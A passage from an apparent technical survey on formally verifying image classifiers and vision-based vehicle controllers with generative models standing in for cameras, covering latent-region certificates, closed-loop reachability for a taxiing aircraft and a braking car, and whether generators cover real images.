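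The study may also exaggerate the effect of dimension alone. It limits the noise in each number of the code separately, so a longer code allows more noise in total. With the same limit per number, the corners of the noise box are twice as far from its centre in 64 dimensions as in 16. The box also varies every number in the code for one image, whereas a semantic input region might need only a few directions in a 64-dimensional latent space, which would make it easier to split.

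The width of the region also mattered. When Le and colleagues raised the permitted noise power from −5 to 5 decibels relative to the signal in another test, NeuralSAT's proofs fell from 81 to 35 out of 300. This time its counterexamples rose from 66 to 125, so the classifier did fail more often with more noise.

An attacker's generator produces the noise. They computed the lowest and highest value of each of its outputs and gave the verifier the resulting box, instead of attaching the generator to the other networks. This works reasonably well for 16 outputs. For a generator that makes images, the box would let every pixel vary independently, which is the main problem with pixel norm balls.

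### Verifying latent regions without the decoder

In 2023, Hanspal and Lomuscio avoided bounding a large decoder by attaching an encoding head to the downstream network. The head computes latent vectors and is invertible, so the verifier can run it backwards.

A simple version of the idea shows why this helps. Suppose the downstream network first turns an image x into a list of features u = f₁(x) and then computes its answer f₂(u). The head e turns the features into a latent vector z = e(u). The verifier can then prove

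$$z \in Z \;\Rightarrow\; f_2\big(e^{-1}(z)\big) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

This statement doesn't involve pixels, so the proof doesn't have to account for a decoder with thousands of outputs. If e maps the features of a real photograph into Z, running the head backwards recovers exactly those features. The certificate therefore covers the photograph without assuming that a generator could produce it.

The method instead relies on the head to encode every photograph of the stated kind inside Z. If the head encodes a foggy stop sign outside Z, the certificate doesn't cover that image, however realistic the fog in the training data was. The auditing method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues has the same weakness, since it also uses an encoder to determine which images count.

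Another risk arises when the head takes the downstream network's own features as input. If those features are the same for a snow-covered sign and a blank white wall, the head must give both images the same latent vector. The latent region then can't include one without the other, and no single answer would be right for both. A decoder might have generated the two images for a person to inspect.

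### How a small generator limits the proof

Ma and colleagues found that increasing a generator's latent numbers from 2 to 64 let it match held-out images more closely in all four of their settings. Le and colleagues found that the number of successful proofs fell almost to zero over a similar range. The two studies used different networks and regions, so the comparison is loose, but a developer who adds latent numbers to improve realism should expect the proof to get harder.

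Higher resolution causes a similar conflict. For the drone experiment, Ma and colleagues used a convolutional generator that produces 64 by 64 pixel images. They report that these images were less precise than the 8 by 16 pixel images in the other experiments, but argue that they still contain the features the controller needs. They also say their method is currently limited to greyscale images, fairly low resolution and a small latent vector.

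The pixel distance ε in the margin premise has to cover any detail that a small generator cannot reproduce. A blurry generator may therefore be easy to bound on its own but still make the whole proof harder.

A developer can reduce ε by giving the downstream network smaller images, because there is less detail to match. But if a camera frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels shrinks to 16 by 8, each remaining pixel averages 16,200 of the original ones. A controller that reads these images may be unable to detect a small obstacle on the runway, even if its certificate is correct.

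## Verifying vision-based controllers with a generator in place of the camera

A classifier only has to label each image correctly, but a controller's commands also move the vehicle and so change the next image. One wrong command may do no harm if later commands correct it, but many small errors in the same direction can take an aircraft off a runway. Researchers therefore usually verify the closed loop, in which each image leads to a command, the command changes the vehicle's state, and the new state determines the next image.

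In *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, Katz (2023) uses collision avoidance to illustrate the difference between open-loop and closed-loop properties. An open-loop property is a rule for one decision, for example that an aircraft should descend if another is above it and both are flying level. The closed-loop property is that the two aircraft do not collide.

### From single commands to reachable states

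Let D be the formula for the vehicle's motion, which gives the next state from the current state and the command. The verifier has no formula for the camera, so the generator takes its place:

$$s_{k+1} = D\big(s_k,\ f(G(s_k, z_k))\big), \qquad z_k \in Z$$

The composed network turns a state and a latent vector into a command. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that methods for controllers that read the state directly therefore also work for controllers that read images.

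A single application of the formula gives the possible states one step ahead, and repeating it gives the reachable sets:

$$R_{k+1} = \{D(s, f(G(s,z))) : s \in R_k,\ z \in Z\}$$

R₀ contains the starting states. If no R_k contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe at every step. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the usual method divides the state space into rectangular cells:

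1. For each cell, a verifier bounds the commands that the controller can give for any state in the cell and any z in Z.
2. The dynamics turn these bounds into a range of possible next states.
3. Every cell that overlaps this range counts as a successor of the original cell.

Rounding up to whole cells can add states to the reachable set but never removes any. Following the successors from the starting cells gives every cell the vehicle could reach. Working backwards from the unsafe cells finds every cell that could lead to one. The remaining cells are provably safe starting points.

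If a step leaves the set of reachable cells unchanged, every later step will too, so a finite computation can prove that a property holds for unlimited time.

Verifying a closed-loop property requires G(s, z) to show the view from state s, though it doesn't require a correct label for each image. If s is 1 metre left of the centre line but the generator draws the runway as seen from 2 metres left, the proof pairs the controller's command with the wrong position.

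### The taxiing aircraft

In the runway problem, the state consists of the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle φ. In the version that Cai and colleagues describe, the rule and the dynamics are

$$\varphi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\varphi_k$$

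The hats mark the network's estimates. The speed v is 5 metres per second, and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 metres.

Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They shrank each one from a 200 by 360 pixel colour picture (216,000 numbers) to the controller's 8 by 16 greyscale pixels (128 numbers). The 16,384 cells form a 128 by 128 grid covering positions up to 11 metres from the centre line and headings up to 30 degrees either way. Each cell spans about 17 centimetres of position and half a degree of heading.

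They checked that the aircraft never leaves the runway, meaning that it stays within 10 metres of the centre line, and that the controller steers it towards the centre and keeps it there. To prove the second property, they started with every state within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the correct heading, and computed the reachable cells step by step. The set of reachable cells shrank towards the centre and stopped changing within 16 seconds, or 80 metres of travel at 5 metres per second.

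This result is much stronger than a set of test runs because it covers every starting state in the range and every sequence of latent vectors in Z. But it applies to a generator that imitates a simulator, which is itself a model of what a real wing-mounted camera would see.

### Why the reachable set was too large

Cai and colleagues found that the older method included many cells the aircraft could not reach, for two reasons.

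One-step error arises because the method combines the extreme states in a cell with the extreme commands, even if they never occur together. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line, its heading is between 0 and 1 degree, and the network's estimates are perfect. The steering command is then between −0.44 and 0 degrees. With these dynamics, holding a small steering angle for one second changes the heading by about the same angle. If the method treats heading and command as independent, it computes a new heading between −0.44 and 1 degree. But a heading of 1 degree always comes with a command of −0.44 degrees, so the true range is 0 to 0.56 degrees, less than half as wide.

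Multi-step error comes from rounding up to whole cells, because each step includes the states that the previous rounding added and then rounds up again.

Cai and colleagues analyzed the generator, controller and dynamics together, from the current state to the next, to reduce one-step error. They first added the dynamics as another network layer and ran α,β-CROWN. This failed because its initial bounds on the steering angle were loose enough to extend past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite. They then used nnenum, a verifier that computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network and records how each one depends on the inputs. They approximated the nonlinear dynamics with a linear function plus an interval wide enough to contain the approximation error.

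Unrolling reduces multi-step error by joining two time steps into one network, so the analysis rounds up to cells only once every two steps. The analysis still computes the one-step sets, since the aircraft could otherwise pass through an unsafe state halfway undetected. Each added step needs its own pair of latent numbers, so the two-step network has six inputs instead of four.

| Method | Cells reached from one cell in two steps | Cells at convergence | Time to convergence | Computing time |
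|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not listed |
| Joined dynamics, one step | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
| Joined dynamics, two steps | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

The older method's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's. In their conclusion, Cai and colleagues call this a 175% reduction, which is impossible; the actual reduction is 64%. Going from one step to two removed 143 cells and took about 77 times as much computation.

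The older method had already proved the properties of the original problem, but it failed when the problem changed slightly. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway. When they used a less thoroughly trained controller, which steers back to the centre more slowly, the one-step and two-step methods both succeeded, but the older method failed.

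Cai and colleagues do not explain why their rerun of the older method converged at 22 seconds when Katz and colleagues had reported 16, even though the starting states and the grid were the same. One possible reason is the time step. Cai and colleagues update the aircraft's motion every 0.05 seconds and hold each steering command for a full second, but Katz and colleagues do not give their time step. A different step, or a looser bound on the motion, would change which cells count as successors. The later time does not mean that the rerun was less precise, since the two-step method took longest to converge and ended with the smallest set.

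### A car that must brake in time

In Cai and colleagues' second problem, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. They divided these ranges into a 100 by 100 grid. The car is safe if it stops before the distance reaches zero. The controller and generator are convolutional, and a second version of each also uses attention. The generator with attention makes 32 by 32 pixel colour images, which have 24 times as many values as the runway images.

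These networks are too large for exact analysis, and some of their layers aren't ReLUs. Cai and colleagues therefore added the dynamics as a final layer and used α,β-CROWN. This works because the dynamics are linear. For each cell, they ran simulations to find the smallest range of successor cells that could be correct, then widened that range until the verifier proved it contained every possible next state.

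With 20 commands per second, the one-step method could not prove any state safe, even for a car that was almost stationary and 60 metres from the stopped vehicle. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. In one step of 0.05 seconds, a car in the slowest and furthest cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres, but this can take it into the next cell, and rounding then adds that cell's full 0.6 metres to the reachable set. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the reachable set extends to the stopped vehicle, although a car at that speed would have moved at most 1.5 metres.

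Rounding can also cancel the effect of the brakes in the proof. If they reduce the speed by less than 0.3 metres per second between roundings, part of the speed range stays in the same cell, and the next rounding restores the whole cell. To show that the car is slowing down, the proof therefore requires a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared if it rounds every 0.05 seconds, but only 2 if it rounds every 0.15 seconds.

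Unrolling helped for this reason, and so did giving commands less often. The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells fall into each group. The 20 Hz and 5 Hz labels follow the paper's main text because the appendix appears to have swapped them.

| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe: 1 step | Proved safe: 2 steps | Proved safe: 3 steps | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
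| Convolutional, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| With attention, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The number of cells proved safe depends mostly on the time between roundings. At 0.1 seconds, the method proves 384 cells safe with two steps at 20 Hz and 390 with one step at 10 Hz. At 0.2 seconds, the figures are 2,892 and 2,859.

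A developer could therefore get a better-looking certificate by making the car less safe. The 5 Hz controller has the most cells proved safe, but it has 154 more unsafe cells than the 20 Hz controller. The undecided cells at 20 Hz are due more to the limits of the method than to any fault in the car.

The proof also covers very little variation in the scene. The generator's four latent numbers follow a standard normal distribution in training, but the verified range for each is only −0.01 to 0.01. About one random draw in 250 million has all four numbers in this range. The study is good evidence that closed-loop analysis can handle convolutional and attention layers, but it gives little evidence about how a car would behave in different weather or traffic.

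Computing time is a further obstacle. Cai and colleagues report that the three-step analysis took 374 hours for the convolutional system and 3,609 hours for the one with attention, in total across all their machines. They also warn that the time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 128 divisions per variable, adding a third variable to the runway problem would increase the number of cells from 16,384 to about 2 million.

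### Checking a sample of starting states

Ma and colleagues draw starting states at random instead of using a grid. For each one, α,β-CROWN bounds the possible commands over every z in Z, and the dynamics turn these bounds into a region of next states. The analysis repeats from that region for K steps, and the starting state passes if no region overlaps the unsafe states. This makes it practical to study a drone whose position and orientation are described by seven numbers, for which a grid with 128 divisions per number would have more than 500 trillion cells.

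They call the result semi-probabilistic because only the starting states are sampled. The amount that the guarantee subtracts from the verified share comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent samples, the chance that the verified share differs from the true one by more than t is at most

$$2e^{-2Nt^2}$$

With 2,000 samples and 95% confidence, t is 0.0304, so the guarantee is the verified share minus about 3.0 percentage points. If 1,900 starting states pass, at least about 92% of all starting states are safe for K steps, assuming the generator is close enough to the camera. Lowering the deduction to one percentage point would require about 18,400 samples.

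The inequality is conservative when nearly every sample passes. If all 2,000 pass, an exact binomial calculation gives a lower bound of 99.85% at the same confidence, instead of 97%. Both figures apply only if starting states occur in use as often as they do in the sampling distribution. If a delivery car starts 100 trips a day and the guarantee covers 97% of starting states, about three trips a day could start from states the guarantee doesn't cover.

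Ma and colleagues tested the method in four settings:

| Setting | Task | Images used to train the generator | Safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Plane 11 simulator | Aircraft following a runway | 20,000 | Within 12.5 m of the centre line |
| CARLA simulator | Car following a lane | 20,000 | Within 1.0 m of the lane centre |
| F1Tenth | Physical one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city | 400, added to the CARLA generator's training | Within 1.0 m of the lane centre |
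| AirSim simulator | Drone avoiding an obstacle | 20,000 | Altitude from 0.2 to 15 m; roll and pitch up to 1.2 radians |

They also trained the controllers, starting from ordinary ones that already performed well. The further training penalized wide bounds on how far the vehicle could stray in K steps, and focused on the starting states that were hardest to verify. They increased K gradually during training. In all four settings, the resulting controllers had better safety bounds than those from three other safe-training methods. The paper plots these bounds against K but does not give their values in the text.

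The safety limits are weaker than they may appear. The roll and pitch limit of 1.2 radians is 69 degrees, and none of the listed drone limits concerns the distance to the obstacle. In the two simulated path-following settings, the limits also extend beyond the generator's training data. The runway images cover positions up to 10 metres from the centre line, but the limit is 12.5 metres; the CARLA images cover positions up to 0.8 metres from the lane centre, but the limit is 1.0 metre. When a reachable set includes positions outside the training range, the proof depends on the generator's images of those positions, which are close to where the vehicle would become unsafe.

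The paper's account of the experiments also gives no value for ε, the pixel distance around each generated image that the verifier must cover.

### How the latent vector changes over time

In all three studies, z can take any value in Z at each step, whatever it was before. The reachable set therefore covers scenes that never change, change slowly or jump from one extreme to the other between consecutive images. A proof that the vehicle is safe holds for any sequence of generated scenes, but the proof may fail because of a sequence that could never happen.

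Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane and a controller misreads the distance by z metres, where z is between −0.2 and 0.2. The controller overcorrects, moving the vehicle back by 1.5 times the distance it reads:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 1.5\,(x_k + z_k) = -0.5\,x_k - 1.5\,z_k$$

If z is always 0.2, the vehicle settles 0.2 metres from the centre. If z alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, the vehicle swings 0.6 metres to each side. With a safety limit of 0.5 metres, the alternating sequence makes the proof fail. That would be a useful warning if z represented the shadows of roadside trees, but a false alarm if it represented fog.

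Letting z vary freely seems reasonable for the runway, because an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second can see quite different centre-line dashes from one second to the next. For weather, a developer could divide Z into small pieces and repeat the whole analysis for each piece, keeping z inside it throughout. Dividing the range of each of the two runway latent numbers into ten would take 100 analyses, and the result would cover only scenes in which z stays within one piece. Cai and colleagues do not divide the latent range.

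Drawing z independently at random at each step would be a more dangerous simplification. Suppose the controller fails only if it misreads ten images in a row, and 1% of latent vectors cause a misreading. With independent draws, the chance of ten misreadings in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. But if those latent vectors represent thick fog, one fog bank can cause all ten, and the chance could be close to 1%. Ma and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem because it holds for every z and uses probability only for the starting states.

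Free variation would be much harder to accept for a controller that compares several images, for example to estimate speed. The analysis would include pairs of frames between which the road surface or the weather changes completely, and the controller's estimate could be almost anything. The analysis would still be sound, but it would probably fail to prove the property. Cai and colleagues suggest video GANs, which generate linked frames, as future work, and expect them to require faster verification.

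*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latent vector z. Its camera model produces exactly one image for each state, and that image only has to make the controller respond as it would to the real one. There is then no need to model how z changes, but the camera model can't represent variation in light or weather that isn't part of the state. The match also depends on the particular controller, so a developer who retrains it has to check the camera model again.

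## Whether the generator covers the images the world produces

Coverage, the premise that every real image of the stated kind lies within ε of a generated one, is a limit on the worst case:

$$\sup_{x \in R_Z}\ \inf_{z \in Z}\ \|x - G(z)\| \le \epsilon$$

For each real image x, the infimum is the distance to the nearest generated image. The supremum is the largest of these distances over all the real images that Z should represent. A single real image further than ε from every generated one makes the statement false, however rarely a camera would record it. The statement can still hold if the generator also produces thousands of images that no camera would ever record.

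### How coverage carries a proof over to a real vehicle

The theorem of Ma and colleagues applies this condition to a closed loop. Their reachable sets allow for the pixel distance ε at every step:

$$\hat R_{k+1} = \{D(s, f(x)) : s \in \hat R_k,\ \|x - G(s,z)\| \le \epsilon \text{ for some } z \in Z\}$$

As before, D describes the vehicle's motion and f is the controller. The proof is by induction. Suppose the set for step k contains every state the real vehicle could be in at that step. In any of those states, the camera records some image x. By the coverage assumption, x lies within ε of a generated image for the same state, so the set for step k+1 includes the state that follows from the controller's command for x. The real vehicle and the analysis begin in the same state, so the computed sets contain all the real states at every step. If the computed sets contain no unsafe state, the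 real vehicle is safe.

The argument fails if the analysis omits the ball of radius ε. The computed sets would then include only the controller's commands for generated images, and a camera image almost never exactly matches a generated image.

The role of ε is less clear in the experiments than in the theorem. Neither Ma and colleagues' March 2025 preprint nor the later conference paper mentions ε among the things α,β-CROWN had to bound. If the computed bounds cover only G(s,z), the reported safety probabilities apply to the real camera only when ε is zero, meaning the generator can reproduce every camera image exactly.

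The conference paper adds a test of the coverage assumption. For each image in a separate test set, Ma and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find the latent vector whose generated image had the lowest mean squared error relative to the test image. The average error fell as the latent vector got longer.

They present this as a validation of the assumption and call it pessimistic, because the search may miss the best latent vector. It is pessimistic for each image they tested, but the assumption concerns the largest distance over all states and surroundings, and they report an average over a test set. They also don't mention keeping the search within the range of −1 to 1 from which they drew latent numbers in training. A close match outside the region that the verifier checked would not count towards coverage.

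### What an average error leaves out

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 real images. The distance to the nearest generated image is 0.01 for 999 of them and 3 for the last one. The mean distance is about 0.013, but coverage of this sample requires ε to be at least 3. The mean squared distance gives the outlier more weight but still doesn't reveal it, because its value of 0.0091 is about what it would be if all 1,000 images were at a distance of 0.095.

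Suppose the classifier's margin is at least 0.5 on every generated image and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. The classifier then gives the right answer on any real image less than 0.05 from a generated one, because 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The 999 close images keep a margin of at least 0.4. For the distant one, the margin could fall by as much as 30, so the proof doesn't cover it. A developer who compared the mean distance of 0.013 with the tolerance of 0.05 would wrongly conclude that the proof covered all 1,000 images.

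An average does support a weaker claim, a limit on how many images can be far from a generated one. At most a tenth of the images can be more than ten times the average distance away, because otherwise the average would be higher. By the same reasoning, with an average of 0.013, at most 26% of the tested images are further than 0.05 from a generated one.

A controller has no class margin, so ε instead widens the range of possible commands. If the steering command changes by at most 5 degrees per unit of distance, an ε of 0.1 can shift it by as much as half a degree in either direction at every step. This enlarges the reachable sets, and the proof may fail.

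The same mean squared error can also require a much larger ε for a larger image, because it corresponds to a larger Euclidean distance. An error of 0.001 per pixel is a distance of 0.36 for an image of 8 by 16 pixels. For the 64 by 64 pixel drone images it is a distance of 2.0, which is enough to turn four pixels from black to white.

### The recall metric and a collapsed generator

Katz and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of distances. For each training image oᵢ, which shows the runway from a known state sᵢ, they computed

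$$d_i = \min_{z \in Z} \|o_i - G(s_i, z)\|_2$$

Recall at a distance r is the share of training images with dᵢ at most r. A single pixel changing from white to black could produce a Euclidean distance of 1, although most of the errors were spread over the image.

This is a better measurement than an ordinary reconstruction test for two reasons. Each minimization was solved with a neural network verification method, so the result doesn't depend on a gradient search finding the best latent vector. The state was also kept fixed, so an image generated for one position can't count as a match for a real image taken from another.

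They used the metric to help choose between the small copying network described earlier and a second small network trained against the larger GAN's discriminator. The second network suffered mode collapse and generated only the stretches of runway between the centre-line dashes.

A view between two dashes is realistic, so training against the discriminator did not penalize missing dashes. But the copying network made a measurable error whenever it left out a dash that the larger GAN drew.

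The copying network's distances were mostly smaller and more tightly grouped than the collapsed network's. The training image that the collapsed network matched worst contained large sections of dash that the network had left out. Katz and colleagues therefore used the copying network for their proofs. A proof using the collapsed network would not have revealed the missing dashes.

They also ran the controller on simulator images and generated ones. Its errors in estimating position and heading had a similar spread on both, and the aircraft followed similar paths from nine starting positions. These comparisons are a useful addition to pixel distances because they measure differences that affect the steering.

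The main weakness of the recall metric is that Katz and colleagues computed it on the same 10,000 images they used for training, all from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. They say that recall measures how well the generator approximates the true set of images only if the training data are representative, and they leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also used the metric only to compare generators. To apply the theorem of Ma and colleagues, a developer would have to set ε to at least the distance at which recall reaches 100% and include a ball of that radius in the proof.

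### What Wong and Kolter prove about conditional autoencoders

Wong and Kolter tried to derive coverage from how a conditional VAE is trained. Each pair in their data has an original image x and an image x̃ of the same scene after a real change, such as different lighting. They define two properties for such a pair. The necessary subset property requires the learned set for x to contain an image close to x̃. The sufficient likelihood property requires the model to give x̃ a high enough probability when it draws latent vectors at random from the allowed region.

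Both theorems assume that training has succeeded for the given pair of images. The encoder takes both images and outputs a distribution over latent vectors. The average squared error of the images decoded from that distribution must be at most some number A. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the prior, which the model predicts from x alone, must be at most half the sum of constants Kᵢ, one for each latent coordinate.

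Under these assumptions, their first theorem states that some latent vector z satisfies

$$\|G(x,z) - \tilde x\|^2 \le \frac{A}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \left\|\frac{z - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right\| \le Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}$$

Here r is the radius of a ball that contains a fraction 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, and B is a constant that approaches 1 as the Kᵢ approach zero.

If every latent vector in the part of the encoder's distribution that holds 90% of its probability had a squared error above A/0.9, the average over the whole distribution would be above A, which contradicts the assumption. At least one of these vectors therefore has a squared error of at most A/0.9, or about 1.11A, which gives the error bound. The limit on the divergence then limits how far this vector can be from the centre of the prior. This second limit is needed because the verifier's region has to be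 fixed before anyone sees x̃.

Wu and colleagues summarize the result as holding with high probability over the latent space for any real pair. That probability, 1 − α, is a share of the latent distribution rather than of images, and whoever applies the theorem chooses it. If the assumption holds for a pair, the latent vector certainly exists.

The assumption may not hold for every pair, because training only reduces the average loss over many pairs. Suppose A is 0.01 for 999 pairs and 9 for one pair photographed in freezing fog. With α = 0.1, the theorem bounds the squared error at about 0.011 for each of the 999 pairs and at 10 for the foggy one. Wu and colleagues describe the assumption as a bound on the population-level loss, but that loss is also an average, so bounding it doesn't establish the assumption for every pair.

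The theorem also requires a large latent region. With eight latent numbers and a perfect match between encoder and prior, a ball that holds 90% of the probability has a radius of about 3.7. The largest regions in the experiments of Wu and colleagues hold less than one part in 2,000 of the probability, so the same reasoning only limits their squared error to about 2,000 times A. The regions they could certify are therefore much smaller than those for which the theorem guarantees a close match.

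Wong and Kolter's own measurements lead to a similar conclusion. Their model of common corruptions, such as fog and blur, in CIFAR-10 photographs had an average divergence of 69.3 on the test pairs. For a pair with that divergence, the square-root term alone is at least 11.8, but their robustness tests on those photographs used radii of at most 10.2.

The second theorem bounds the average squared error over random draws from the region by A·H/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with the Kᵢ and r. Wong and Kolter use this bound to justify generating extra training images. Because it covers only the average, it doesn't help with a proof that must hold for every latent vector. With divergences this large, it is also presumably too loose to be informative.

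They also measured how closely the learned sets matched test images. The mean error was 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for changes in lighting. If the first figure is a squared error per pixel value, as its size suggests, a typical pixel value is off by 0.07, or 18/255. That is more than twice the radius of 8/255 at which verification is already difficult.

They do consider the worst case, however, when choosing the latent radius. They take the smallest ball that contains the encoder's mean for every pair in a validation set, because they consider a region that is too large generally better than one that is too small. This can make verification difficult. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, half of the encodings lay within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters lay within 10.2. Reducing the radius to 3.9 would make verification easier but would leave out half the encodings.

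### What held-out images can establish

No finite set of images can prove a statement about every image, but it can limit how common the exceptions are. Suppose a share q of real images lie further than ε from anything the generator can produce. The chance that n independent images all fall within ε is

$$(1-q)^n$$

This chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. If none of the n images falls outside, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the uncovered share is below about 3/n. For 1,000 images the limit is 0.3%, and for 10,000 it is 0.03%.

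The developer doesn't have to choose ε in advance. If ε is the largest distance found among the n images, the same limit applies to the share of future images that lie further away. However, the n images must be ones that weren't used to train the generator or choose Z. An approximate search for the nearest generated image is enough, because an image counts as covered if the search finds any latent vector in Z whose generated image is within ε of it.

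Even if only 0.03% of frames were uncovered, a camera recording 30 frames per second would produce one about every two minutes, assuming they were spread evenly. In a closed loop, the theorem of Ma and colleagues requires coverage at every step. If 0.03% of images were uncovered at each of 100 steps, up to 3% of runs could include at least one uncovered image. This would add to the roughly three percentage points that their guarantee already subtracts for sampling starting states.

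The images must also be independent. Consecutive frames from one drive share the same weather and camera lens, so 10,000 of them are much weaker evidence than 10,000 frames from different drives.

Finally, the limit applies only to the distribution the images came from. If the developer collects test images in summer, the result does not apply to winter. The controller can also change the distribution, because a different steering policy takes the vehicle to different positions and so produces different views.

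### Conditions missing from the training data

Held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images. If that collection has no images of a low sun reflecting off a wet runway, the generator probably can't produce that view, and testing on held-out images won't reveal the problem. The downstream network may have been trained on similar data. If so, it is also most likely to fail in the missing conditions.

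One reply is to add a norm ball around every generated image, as in the theorem of Ma and colleagues. This works for sensor grain and other small differences. But glare that brightens a patch of 3 by 4 pixels by 0.5 changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.7. In an 8 by 16 pixel image, a ball of that radius also allows any three pixels to switch between black and white, which may be enough to erase a dash of the centre line. Few controllers could pass such a test, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to.

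Enlarging the latent region isn't a reliable solution either. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* argues that latent numbers have no physical meaning, so developers have to choose wide bounds that cover far more images than the real camera would produce. Even a region that contains thousands of distorted runways can miss real conditions, such as a wet runway.

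That paper's alternative, a camera model judged partly by the controller's response, suggests a different condition, in which closeness depends on the command and not on the pixels:

$$\sup_{s,\omega}\ \inf_{z}\ |f(h(s,\omega)) - f(G(s,z))| \le \eta$$

Here h(s,ω) is again the real camera image in state s and surroundings ω, and η is the largest permitted difference in the command. Glare would be harmless as long as it left the steering unchanged. This condition replaces both coverage and the margin, and a developer can test it by running the controller on real images. But it must still hold in all possible surroundings, including those nobody has photographed, which these tests can't check.

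Another reply is to collect richer data and build better generators. Wu and colleagues suggest that when a proof fails, the counterexample can show where the generator needs more training images. This only works for conditions that the generator can already produce, even if badly, because every counterexample is an image it generates.

Generators are improving. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* describes a world model, a learned model of what the camera will show, whose latent numbers have a physical basis. It reproduces held-out frames more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. Using it, the verification procedure resolved over 80% of the state space on a benchmark with colour images that had no previously reported results. If every latent number stands for a known quantity, a developer can at least read the list and notice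 that water on the runway is missing. But a close match to held-out frames is evidence only about the conditions in those frames.

Training with a generator can also help in conditions absent from the generator's training data. Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on difficult images from their model of 12 corruptions, then tested it on three other corruptions. It was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 85.0% for training directly on the 12 corruptions. A classifier may therefore do well on images the generator doesn't cover, but these results only measure average accuracy, and a certificate doesn't cover the three extra corruptions.

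Some researchers avoid the coverage assumption by measuring the perception network's errors directly and using conformal prediction to calculate a limit on the next error. For example, a developer can measure the network's errors on 999 images with known states and take the 950th smallest as the limit. If the next image comes from the same source, the network's error on it will be within the limit with a probability of at least 95%. The reachability analysis can then allow for any error up to the limit, without modelling the image.

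A single limit on perception error for all states can be far too cautious. If a network misjudges a car's position by up to 0.1 metres near the centre of the lane and up to 0.5 metres near the edge, the analysis has to allow for errors of up to 0.5 metres everywhere. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the limit vary with the state, and gets tighter safety guarantees than earlier methods on the mountain car, a standard control problem. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to divide the state space to make the limits as tight as possible, and reports less conservative results in two case studies.

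Dividing the state space requires more data. A simple way to get 95% confidence over a run of 50 steps is to allow a 0.1% chance of error at each step, which takes at least 999 calibration images. If the state space is divided into ten parts that each need their own limit, the total is about 10,000 images.

These methods improve on an untested assumption by taking measurements on images, but they don't protect against rare conditions. If 1% of the calibration images show fog, a 95% limit can hold even if the network fails on all of them. If none show fog, the limit isn't valid for a foggy day. A developer can reduce the first problem by sampling each known condition separately. For example, 300 independent images taken in night fog, all within ε of a generated image, would limit the uncovered share of night-fog images to about 1%. The developer still has to anticipate each condition and collect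 images of it.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues address changes in conditions after verification. They model the system as a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain ranges. According to the research group's own summary, TEA Lab's *new preprint unified vv for vision systems*, verification provides the safety guarantee and validation quantifies how far it applies to the real world. The combined guarantee adapts to conditions that differ from the original data, so a developer could learn that it has become weaker in a new place instead of assuming that it still holds. So far, the evidence comes from an artificial perception model and the mountain car, both much simpler than a road or a runway.

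## Applying a latent certificate to a particular real image

If coverage holds, some latent vector in Z produces an image close to a given photograph x. To apply a certificate to x, a developer also has to find such a vector. An encoder E can estimate it, and the generator can turn the estimate back into an image, called the reconstruction. The inversion error is the distance between the photograph and its reconstruction:

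$$r(x) = \|x - G(E(x))\|$$

A certificate centred on E(x) applies to the images

$$\{G(E(x) + d) : \|d\| \le \delta\}$$

This set contains the reconstruction and its variations. It contains x only if one of those images happens to equal x exactly.

### A photograph outside its own certified region

Suppose a generator G makes two-pixel images in which both pixels have the same brightness, so G(z) = (z, z). The encoder averages the two pixels. The downstream network reports a crack in the road surface if the pixels differ by more than 0.1.

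A photograph of an undamaged road, x = (0.6, 0.4), contains some sensor grain. Its encoding is E(x) = 0.5, and its reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5). The network correctly classifies every image the generator can make, including this reconstruction, as "no crack", so a verifier will certify any latent region. But the network misclassifies x itself as "crack".

Running the network on x would reveal this mistake. But the developer wanted the certificate to cover variations of x, such as the same road in brighter light. Those photographs would probably contain grain too, and the developer usually doesn't have them to test.

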